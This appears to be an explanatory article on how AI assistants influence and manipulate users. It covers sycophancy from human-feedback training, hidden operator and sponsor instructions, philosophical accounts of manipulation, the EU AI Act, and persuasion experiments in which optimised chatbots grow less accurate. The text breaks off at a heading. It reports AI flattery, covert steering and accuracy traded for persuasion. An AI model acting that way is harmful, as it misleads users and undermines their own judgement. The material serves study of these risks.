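# Manipulation by AI systems and whether a user can stay outside their influence

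## How an AI assistant can influence the person using it

An AI assistant is a program that answers people in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT. By OpenAI's own count, more than 1.2 billion people use it each week (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, October 2026). People ask assistants for facts, talk decisions through with them, and have them draft letters that a person then signs.

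An AI assistant can change what a person believes, wants, chooses or writes. Any such effect is *influence*, whether it is good or bad, intended or accidental. For example, a correct answer about train times influences the traveller who reads it. *Persuasion* is narrower and means trying to change someone's attitude or choice by communicating with them. *Manipulation* is influence that works in a wrongful way, though philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong.

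### How a model learns to answer

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. In the first phase of training, the developer (the company that makes the model) runs it over an enormous body of writing and adjusts the numbers a little each time, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. After this phase, the model can continue a recipe or a rant equally well, but it is not yet an assistant.

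The second phase of training turns the model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, explains that OpenAI trains its models further on text laid out as conversations, in which the model plays a single participant. People then read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict which replies people will prefer, and adjusts the first model until its replies score highly on that prediction. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply can supply the same kind of data.

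A rating records what a reader liked at the moment of reading. High ratings usually go to good replies, but a reply can also be rated highly because it sounded confident or agreed with the rater, and training reinforces whatever gets high ratings. One known result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate.

Developers write documents to guide how their assistants behave. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, described the first version of OpenAI's document as a set of guidelines for the rating process, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that it directly shapes how the company's assistant, Claude, behaves. Neither company claims full success. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the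 company's intentions, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. An assistant's replies can therefore reflect both intended and unintended behaviour, and a user cannot tell from a reply whether the developer intended the behaviour.

### Instructions the user does not see

Many people reach a model through another organization's service, such as a bank's help desk, a tutoring app, or a campaign's website. That organization writes a standing message that the model receives before anything the user types. Anthropic calls such an organization an *operator*. OpenAI calls it a *developer*, which is confusing because that word usually means the company that trained the model.

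A model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its sender, and OpenAI ranks the senders. Fixed rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's own messages, the operator's, the user's, and finally a set of soft defaults that context alone can change. When the operator's and user's instructions conflict, the operator's take priority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop has told its assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own goods, so when a customer asks for a competitor's product, the assistant mentions the shop's similar ones. The user may not know that the operator has given any instructions, and by default the model keeps their wording private.

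Operators can use the same power on political questions. OpenAI wants its models, by default, to set out the main positions on a disputed question and take no side, but operators can override this. In OpenAI's example, an operator instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action, the reply that OpenAI marks as correct is an argument against it. OpenAI says that the user may not know about the override and that it generally gives operators broad latitude here, although some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies.

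Under the same document, the assistant may not steer users to pursue an agenda of its own. The two rules are compatible because the agenda in the example is the operator's. This distinction matters less to the user than to OpenAI, because the user sees the same words whether the agenda is the operator's or the assistant's.

OpenAI has promised never to use its own hidden messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. It also tells its models not to mislead users by silently following hidden instructions, but it makes a sizeable exception for instructions that their writer has labelled confidential. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it gives Claude, while other labs don't publish theirs, according to Lawfare, a law and policy outlet. The line Lawfare quotes tells Claude to leave out bullet points when the user asks. Publishing these instructions helps with the lab's own product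 but doesn't reveal what an outside operator has written.

### A tenant and a rent cap

Suppose a tenant pays $1,500 a month and her landlord has announced a 12% increase. The city council is considering a cap that would hold increases to 3% a year. She has no settled view of it. She asks an assistant, comes to favour the cap over the course of an evening, and has the assistant draft her letter to the council. Her change of mind could have started in several places:

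- The developer's training sets how much room the objections to rent caps get when nobody has asked for them.
- The operator's instructions may favour a side. She could be using a chatbot on the site of a tenants' union, or of a landlords' association.
- A sponsor may have paid to reach her.
- The model may have habits that no one chose, such as opening with whatever suits the person asking.
- Her own cues count too. If she mentions the 12% increase in her first sentence, the model has a good indication of which answer she would welcome.

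The sponsor is the newest of these. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by October they were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* states that advertisements are labelled, kept separate from the answers and do not influence them. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* reported at the launch that OpenAI matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation and to past chats, and shows none in conversations about politics. That exclusion should cover the tenant's question about the cap, but it might not cover a question about finding a cheaper flat.

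In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of a format in which a user clicks an advertisement and starts a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. This format makes it harder to keep answers separate from advertisements. How much a sponsor gains seems to depend heavily on presentation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 participants chose among five books. Random choice would have selected a sponsored book 20% of the time. Participants selected one between 22% and 61% of the time, depending on the condition, and the 22% result was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

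### The loop, turn by turn

A model computes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. The user's messages therefore shape the replies, which in turn affect what the user thinks and types next.

The tenant's first message mentions her 12% rent increase and asks whether the rent cap would help people like her. Three of the reply's four paragraphs are about what a cap does for people who already rent, and the last warns that landlords may build or let fewer homes. Every sentence is defensible, but the order of the points and the space given to each follow from the way she asked the question.

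The user asks about the first point, how much she would save. The assistant calculates that she would face an increase of $45 a month instead of $180, saving her $1,620 over the year. The figure is correct, but it makes her see a policy she had no opinion about in terms of her own savings. The assistant has not calculated what a housing shortage might cost her, because she did not ask.

In her third message, the user writes that the warning about housing supply sounds like what landlords always claim. The conversation the model is responding to now suggests that she is leaning toward the rent cap. The reply acknowledges that landlords have an interest in the matter. It adds that the cap may have little effect on supply if it exempts new buildings, but she does not check whether it does.

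Then the tenant asks for the letter. The draft contains a paragraph about children who have to change schools when their parents can't afford to stay. She has no children and had never thought of this. She keeps the paragraph because it is good, changes the greeting and signs the letter. The next day she makes the point about schools to a neighbour as her own argument.

If the user had first asked whether rent caps reduce the number of homes for rent, the same model with the same instructions might have led her to a different view. It is hard to attribute the change in her view to either her or the assistant alone, because both contributed a little in each turn.

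The loop can also continue across conversations. OpenAI counts memory and custom instructions among the things that determine what a user gets, so a leaning the user shows in one chat can become part of the context for another chat a month later. In a very long chat, ChatGPT drops some of the text the model would otherwise read, and the user may not know what was dropped. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's always-on agents, which watch a user's connected email and calendar and flag changes unprompted. Such agents affect what users think about before they have asked anything.

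### Three senses of being outside the loop

Someone who says a chatbot has no hold over them could mean any of three things. They may be *uninfluenced*, meaning the system has no effect on them. They may be *aware*, meaning they know what effect it has. Or they may be *in control*, meaning they can accept or reject the effect for their own reasons. People tend to confuse these, but a person could be any one of them without being the others.

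| The tenant's situation | Uninfluenced | Aware | In control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The savings figure wins her over. She knows it did, checks it against her lease and keeps her view because the figure holds up. | No | Yes | Yes |
| She learns that a tenants' union wrote the instructions and wants to return to being undecided, but she can't shake the thought of the children changing schools. | No | Yes | No |
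| She believes she favoured the cap all along. She would still drop the view if the council's own study went against it. | No | No | Yes |
| She already favoured the cap, weighs the replies fairly and ends exactly where she would have ended anyway. Afterwards she credits the assistant with convincing her. | Yes | No | Yes |
| She dismisses everything a chatbot produces, and knows that the replies left her unmoved. A sound objection would have bounced off too. | Yes | Yes | No |

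The third row is the most open to dispute, because one could argue that nobody controls an effect they cannot see. The tenant can remove the effect by giving up the belief if the evidence turns against it. But she doesn't know where the belief came from, so its origin can't be her reason for giving it up. How much control that leaves her depends on whether the origin of a belief is itself a reason to doubt it.

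A user can also be aware of one part of an assistant's influence and not another. The tenant knows that the assistant wrote most of her letter, but she may not realize that the letter then hardened her opinion.

### How researchers measure influence

Nobody can observe what the tenant would have thought if she had never opened the app that evening, so researchers compare groups instead. They ask people to rate their agreement with a claim, usually from 0 to 100, then randomly assign them to talk to a persuasive assistant or to join a control group that does not. Everyone then rates the claim again, and the change in a person's rating is called an *attitude shift*. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their average final ratings estimates the conversation's effect.

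The measured effect of an AI on a person's views depends on what the control group does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an analysis of 16,088 conversations, the control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics, so the estimate excludes any effect of merely chatting with a machine for a while. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) includes a different comparison, between people who conversed with a model and people who read a fixed message it had generated. With GPT-4o, conversation moved ratings 2.94 points further. That figure measures only what the back-and-forth adds, so a reader who takes it for the AI's whole effect will badly underestimate that effect.

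The conversations in that study lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, so a study that measures the effect only at the end of the chat records it at its strongest.

Some researchers report results in standard deviations instead of points. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's rating lies from the average. If it is 30 points, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations is about 11 points on the 100-point scale (0.36 × 30 = 10.8). If people agree more and the standard deviation is 20 points, the same effect is about 7 points.

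These figures are all averages, so a shift of 11 points could mean that everyone moved 11 points, or that one person in five moved 55 points and the rest did not move. An experiment can therefore show that conversations like the tenant's change people's minds without showing that her conversation changed her mind.

The conversation that most raises the tenant's rating of the cap may not be the one that gets her to post the letter. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) combined five models with three kinds of conversation and found no correlation, across the 15 conditions, between how far a condition moved attitudes and how far it moved behaviour. With only 15 conditions, the study could have missed a modest correlation. In a second study, the more people reported learning, the more their attitudes shifted (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect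 match), but reported learning had no such link with what they did.

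## What makes an influence manipulative

A tenant's rating of a rent cap could rise by 11 points because she read good evidence or because she believed a lie. Whether anyone manipulated her depends on what changed her mind and how, not on the size of the change.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

*Rational persuasion* means giving someone reasons they can weigh for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influence by honest argument, after which people authentically endorse what they come to believe. The report describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding in order to achieve a goal.

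*Coercion* leaves a person with no acceptable alternative. A landlord coerces the tenant if he threatens to evict her for writing to the council. She understands what is happening and still makes the decision. *Deception* causes a false belief, for instance that the council has already rejected the cap. Manipulators often deceive, but they can also mislead by choosing which true statements to make.

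Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use the word *nudge* for a subtle influence built into a choice to help people choose better without forcing them. For example, a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level, or a surgeon tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation instead of saying that 10% die. Some defenders of nudges argue that such nudges cannot be manipulation, because some food has to be at eye level. An AI assistant's developer could make the same argument about the order of paragraphs in a reply.

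*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's 2018 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised March 2026), answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse Jones, who uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, some paragraph of the reply must come first, but an operator who chooses which one in order to steer the tenant still has to justify the steering.

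People call many kinds of behaviour manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, sulking until someone gives in, exaggerating the benefits of a choice, and making people doubt their own judgement. Some of these trick the target and others pressure them. Most of the difficulty in defining manipulation comes from trying to cover both.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, a manipulator affects a person's decision in a way that the person isn't aware of and could not easily become aware of. Manipulators usually do this by exploiting a vulnerability, such as the tendency to judge the same odds differently when the wording changes, but the influence is manipulative because it is hidden.

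This explains why people who discover a manipulation feel played. If the tenant had known that someone was trying to influence her, she could have allowed for it, as she allows for a salesman's enthusiasm. Current AI research still relies on this idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which proposes an interface for exposing a model's manipulative tactics, says that manipulation often works covertly, by hiding the influencer's intentions or using emotional and cognitive weaknesses to avoid scrutiny.

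Sunstein objects that "hidden" is hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts a frightening picture on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology of fear. Defenders of the account reply that nobody knows all the causes of their own decisions, so people rely on reasonable assumptions. A smoker assumes that health officials put the picture there to discourage him from smoking. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had paid for the picture to get smokers to switch to drinking. This reply applies well to assistants. The tenant doesn't know how training determined the order of the paragraphs, but she reasonably assumes that no landlords' association is paying for it.

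The harder objection is that some manipulation happens in the open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects several cases. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know what he is doing. In another, from Moti Gorin, two colleagues are up for the same promotion, and one openly tempts the other, a recovering alcoholic, to drink.

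Defenders of the hidden-influence account deny that such cases are manipulation. They argue that if Janice cannot resist the guilt, her father has coerced her. If she can resist it but doesn't, she has acted on a bad reason, but the decision is hers. This reply is consistent, but it leaves out the fact that her father repeats himself because guilt works on her, whether or not the trip is dangerous, and most people would object to that.

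Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on the victim's awareness rather than on what the manipulator does. If influence must stay hidden to count, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops being a manipulator when the buyer sees through him, and the obvious remedy for manipulation becomes educating its victims. Defenders can reasonably reply to the salesman example that a trick that fails can still be a manipulative practice even though it manipulated no one, just as a lie that nobody believes is still a lie.

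### Bypassing reason

A second family of accounts starts from the idea that a manipulator gets around a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this covers only influence that works without any thought, as in the popular picture of subliminal advertising, where a flash of "Drink Coke" sends people to the shop. Hardly any influence works that way. The literal reading implies that Janice's father hasn't manipulated her, because she deliberates all weekend.

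On a loose account, manipulation means bringing non-rational influences into someone's deliberation. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", while leaving the person's options unchanged. This account is too broad. A photograph of a diseased lung may tell a smoker nothing new, and a candidate's interview suit gives the panel almost no evidence of what he is like on other days, but few people would call either manipulation. One could widen "reason" to include fitting emotions, but would then need a way to tell which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the original question of what makes an influence manipulative.

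The most promising version drops the claim that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Massimo Renzo, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that manipulators need their targets to reason, and exploit that reasoning so that the targets fail to respond properly to the reasons they have. This fits conversational AI better than the idea of subliminal influence does, because an assistant that fills its replies with facts keeps the user reasoning throughout.

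It is difficult to say which reasons count. The tenant has a self-interested reason to back the cap, since it would save her $1,620 in a year. She may also have a moral reason to think about people who are still looking for a home. A reply that dwells on her savings helps her respond to the self-interested reason but may keep her from responding to the moral one. Whether it interferes with her reasoning depends on which reasons the theory counts, and according to the entry, the approach is hard to assess until its defenders settle this.

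### Faulty mental states

In a 1996 paper, Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make theirs fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if the person dwells on something that matters less to the choice at hand, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago is the model case. He gives Othello false beliefs, then suspicions the evidence doesn't support, then a murderous jealousy.

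This account has an advantage with AI systems because it includes attention. An assistant can say only true things and still leave the tenant with a badly skewed sense of what is important. The same reply can also count as manipulative under the hidden-influence account, but only because it is covert.

Philosophers disagree about whose standard determines whether a mental state is faulty. Noggle in 1996 used the influencer's own standard. On that view, a tenants' union that sincerely regards warnings about housing supply as landlord propaganda does not manipulate someone by omitting those warnings. Others, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, under which the union does manipulate that person if the warnings were sound. The subjective standard is lenient toward fanatics, while the objective one counts people who are honestly wrong as manipulators unless it also requires them to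 know better.

Pressure is the main source of counterexamples. A teenager who nags for a new phone plants no false belief and hides nothing. In his 2025 book, Noggle responds with the Mistake Account, which holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces *akrasia*, which means acting against one's own better judgement. The nagged parent still thinks the phone is a bad idea but buys it to stop the noise. Shlomo Cohen doubts that pressure works this way, and a variation on the example gives one reason for doubt. If the parent rationally decides that an evening's peace is worth the price of a phone, she has made no mistake, but the nagging still looks manipulative.

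### Careless influence

Klenk moves the test from the target's state of mind to the influencer's. Someone acts manipulatively, on his account, if two things are true:

- They aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- They disregard whether the method reveals to that person whatever reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Under this test, an influence is manipulative if the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk's example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show people why a pause would do them good, but they are manipulative if the designers would have sent them anyway to keep people opening the app.

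The guilt trip and the tempting colleague both fail the test, even if nothing is hidden. So does a shopkeeper who arranges his window to sell coats without much caring whether the arrangement reveals anyone's reasons to buy one. Klenk accepts this. He uses "manipulation" as a morally neutral term, and thinks a parent who gets a small child into the bath by whatever works often does nothing wrong. But anyone who wants to know which influences to object to then needs a second theory to separate the wrongful careless influences from the harmless ones.

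### Five versions of the tenant's evening

The accounts come apart when one varies the tenant's conversation.

- **One-sided facts.** The operator has told a general-purpose assistant to leave out the evidence on housing supply. Everything it tells her is true.
- **Open advocacy.** The chatbot of a tenants' union says at the start that it campaigns for the cap, and gives her the union's honest reasons.
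- **Flattery that nobody designed.** The assistant keeps telling her how well she understands housing policy, because people who rated replies in training liked praise. She stops checking her views.
- **A concealed sponsor.** A landlords' association pays to have the assistant argue against the cap. The arguments are respectable, and she takes them for disinterested advice.
- **Steering for her own good.** A charity judges, correctly, that the cap would help her. It tells the assistant to keep bringing up her savings until she writes to the council, and not to mention the instruction.

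| | Hidden influence | Non-rational influence | Faulty mental states | Carelessness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided facts | Yes | No | Yes, if the operator thinks the missing evidence matters | Yes, if the operator chose the facts for their effect |
| Open advocacy | No | No | No | No, if the union wants her to see its reasons |
| Undesigned flattery | No | Yes | No | No |
| Concealed sponsor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the sponsor would have used any argument that worked |
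| Steering for her good | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The second column uses the loose version of the bypassing account, which does not count the sponsor's influence as manipulative because the tenant weighs the arguments. But she cannot weigh where they came from. An account that gives no grounds for objecting to a secret sponsor is missing something important, and the same problem would arise with an assistant that quietly promotes a sponsor's products.

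The accounts divide differently when the charity steers the tenant for her own good. She ends up with a true belief about what the cap would do for her and a letter that serves her interests, so she has made no mistake of the kind a mistake-based theory requires. Yet most people would still mind if they found out they had been steered this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target. Many say instead that it undermines the target's autonomy. Sarah Buss disagrees because, in her view, manipulated people still make their own choices. Renzo's explanation seems to fit this case best, because the charity aims at the tenant's welfare but does not treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

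Even so, the charity may not be acting wrongly all things considered. Marcia Baron holds that special circumstances can defeat or outweigh the presumption against manipulation. Misdirection in a football match is not wrong at all, and tricking a terrorist into revealing a bomb's location might be somewhat wrong but still justified.

Perhaps no single definition will match everyone's judgments about which cases are manipulative. Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation is a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble the clear examples more or less closely depending on how many features they share, such as exploiting weaknesses, lack of transparency and effects the target doesn't want. Barnhill argues that for many purposes it is more useful to name the feature that prompted the complaint, and ask whether that feature is objectionable, than to decide whether the influence counts as manipulation.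 For the tenant, "The assistant was paid for by someone who stands to lose from the cap" is a more useful complaint than "the assistant manipulated me", and easier to check.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

All three verdicts on undesigned flattery are "no" because nobody was trying to make the tenant overconfident.

1. To manipulate someone is to steer her toward an end.
2. Only something with intentions can steer a person toward an end.
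3. A language model has no intentions.
4. So a language model cannot manipulate anyone. At most, a person can manipulate someone with it.

The first two premises draw support from how people react to different causes. Someone who learns that warm weather made her more generous doesn't feel manipulated, but she would if she learned that a fundraiser had turned up the heating. Noggle's account includes this distinction. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls it the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept, and describes it as a theory about an agent who intentionally influences someone's attitudes.

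Baron thinks someone can manipulate another person without being aware of it, if they want that person to do something and are reckless about how they bring it about. Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan is plausibly manipulating them without ever having consciously meant to. Small children manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans. These cases show that a manipulator need not intend to manipulate. But they all involve someone who wants something, so they don't by themselves refute the second premise.

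AI systems make it harder to define manipulation by the manipulator's intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical program that tries many versions of a website and keeps whichever ones make people stay longest. It could end up with a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Something similar has happened in conversation. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts how Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google did not intend to convince him. Because it is hard to know whether to attribute an intention to the system itself, the paper defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs.

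Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) challenge the third premise in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They say a system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about whether the system has a mind and doesn't reduce the designers' responsibility. The definition is meant to distinguish a reply that happens to manipulate someone from a systematic pattern that serves a goal.

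There are several proposed ways to test whether an AI system intends to influence a user. One, from the computer scientist Hal Ashton, draws on criminal law. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Another test asks whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. For example, one could train two copies of an assistant, one with raters who like praise and one with raters who dislike it. If only the first copy flatters, that would show that training selected the flattery for its effect, though perhaps not that the finished model plans anything when it talks to a user. Ashton's conditions are harder to check, because we cannot simply look up what a language model foresees or what benefits it.

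Carroll and colleagues describe AI manipulation in terms of four dimensions, which are incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Flattery that no one designed into a system can illustrate how these dimensions work.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. More exactly, one draws a diagram of causes and effects and looks for a path from the system's actions to its reward that passes through some state of the user. In the flattery case, praise makes the rater feel clever, which leads to a higher rating. The incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since training may never find it. A model can also pick up manipulative phrasing without an incentive, by imitating human writing that contains it. Incentives are still worth looking for because developers can change them.

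*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. The tenant sees the compliments, but she doesn't see that training favoured them because they please. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking users can't settle the matter, because they may be wrong about how the system works and the question itself may prompt a yes. The designers may not know how it works either.

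*Harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and that comparison is hard to choose. Comparing the tenant with how she was before the chat would count everything she learned as harm. Carroll and colleagues prefer to estimate how she would have changed without the system, which is what a control group is used for in an experiment.

They describe problems with each of the four and do not combine them into a definition. They conclude that, without an agreed definition or reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people when no designer intended it. Some researchers avoid the question by classifying behaviour directly. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in longer conversations, lists concealing facts and winning trust by "excessive catering" among its strategies. Under a scheme like that, the one-sided facts and the flattery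 can both count as manipulation, whether or not anyone intended them.

There are also positions in between. A blog post on the site of Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests looking for manipulation within *non-accidental* influence, a category that can include recommender systems and generative AI. Flattery that training reliably produces is not accidental, even if nobody wanted it. Another position traces the fault to the developer, who may have taken too little care over what the model would learn from the ratings. Klenk's account fits this position only in part. The developer aims to satisfy users and may well disregard whether satisfying replies show them their reasons. But it has no aim concerning the tenant's confidence in her views on rent, so its negligence there is like that of a builder who never checks the wiring.

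Klenk went further in 2021, suggesting that machines might be able to influence people only through manipulation, because most machines could not grasp what a reason is. That argument looks weaker now that an assistant can set out the case for and against a rent cap in detail. Still, a system can list someone's reasons without having chosen its reply *because* the reply reveals them.

The four-step argument gives a good reason not to blame a model as one would blame a con man, but it doesn't give the tenant a reason to be less wary of flattery. The flattery inflates her confidence just as much whether or not there is someone behind it.

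### The test in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits companies and others from selling or using an AI system under conditions that must all hold together:

- The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
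- As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" suggests that the Act requires intent, while "or the effect" suggests that it does not. Before the Act's adoption, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed identifying purposefully manipulative techniques by incentives, intent and covertness, using the same functional sense of intent as Carroll and colleagues. This would exclude systems that manipulate only incidentally. They also warned against relying too heavily on covertness, because guilt trips can be manipulative without being covert.

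*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a chatbot can have an intention to manipulate through its designer's intention, and that foreseeable harm might be enough, as in negligence law. The paper concedes that this becomes more complicated when a system acts independently of its designer.

The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, cover techniques that objectively aim to undermine people's free choice, even if a system learned them from its data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. The tenant's flattery could therefore be prohibited even if no one designed it. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, such as the union's open campaign.

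The harm condition makes the legal test much narrower than the philosophical ones. A tenant who doesn't send a letter to her council has hardly suffered significant harm, so the test probably doesn't cover the concealed sponsor, although his influence can count as manipulative under three of the four accounts. The test might cover a lender who used the same methods to get her into a loan she can't repay. The charity is even less likely than the sponsor to be covered. According to the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is unlikely to cause significant harm. Under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, it would still be manipulation.

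*Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that small effects can add up, as when people lose years to scrolling, an afternoon at a time. A sponsor who turned ten thousand tenants against the cap might seriously harm all of them, and the Article covers harm to groups. But a regulator would have to show that the assistant's techniques changed the tenants' decisions, and transcripts of the conversations alone could not establish that.

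## How far a persuasive chatbot changes beliefs

In the large experiments of 2025 and 2026, a chatbot told to argue one side of a political question typically moved people's ratings by 4 to 13 points out of 100, in conversations of 6 to 14 minutes. One experiment instead hid the persuasion inside eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, and the effect almost disappeared. How worried to be about AI persuasion depends largely on why these results differ.

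### Facts in bulk

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers randomly varied the strategy the model had to use. Some models had to tell stories or recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values. Others tried deep canvassing, which means listening at length and with sympathy before making a case. Others got only a basic instruction to be as persuasive as they could.

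The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, such as "Rents here rose 8% last year" but not "families deserve security", and called this count *information density*. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more people, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra attitude shift. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among models trained by commercial developers.

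These are correlations, because the researchers randomized the instructions and not the number of claims. A model told to use facts may also sound more authoritative or write longer replies. Later work in which researchers slowed the model down gives better evidence that volume matters.

### What training, size and personal data add

Larger models persuade somewhat better. A tenfold increase in the computation used for the first phase of training was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 1.6 points. Later training can matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison.

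The researchers also trained for persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a version of GPT-4o to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted shift. Developers train assistants on ratings in a similar way, but the target there is approval rather than a change of opinion. The method raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with one of the GPT-4o versions. An organization with a modest budget could do the same. The method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of the commercial models, which were already heavily trained.

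Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive, adding 0.4 points on average and no more than 1 in any version. Some models received the person's opening rating and their written explanation of it, and some had also been trained with details such as age and party. Fitting the argument to the person may still help, because any model in a conversation can already respond to what the person types. The experiment is also weak evidence about an assistant that has months of someone's chats in memory.

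The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. The share fell from 78% to 62% when the more persuasive version of GPT-4o had to argue using information, and GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. For a chatbot that combined every persuasive feature, the researchers estimated an attitude shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

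The study gives some evidence that the falsehoods are not what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not detectably more persuasive. That test is weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. However, inaccurate claims also gave no extra advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model told to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones.

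### Voters in three elections

People may be easier to move on a policy they have barely considered than on a candidate they have watched for years. In a December 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the American part of the study recruited 2,306 people before the 2024 presidential election. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the median conversation lasted about six minutes. In conversations about policy, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points towards her, and a chatbot arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points towards him.

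The effect on Trump's supporters was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they also outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. But an advertisement takes much less of a voter's time than a conversation, so comparing the effect of one advertisement with that of one conversation favors the chatbot.

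Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where opposing voters moved by up to 10 points. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said in an AFP report carried by Vanguard that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched their stated vote, as did about one in 25 in the United States. He cautioned that these were intentions, not actual votes. About a third of the effect in the United States remained a month later.

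Facts mattered here too, since chatbots told not to use them were far less persuasive. Most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made inaccurate claims more often. Rand attributed this to the models' training data.

### Debaters, canvassers and a slowed-down AI

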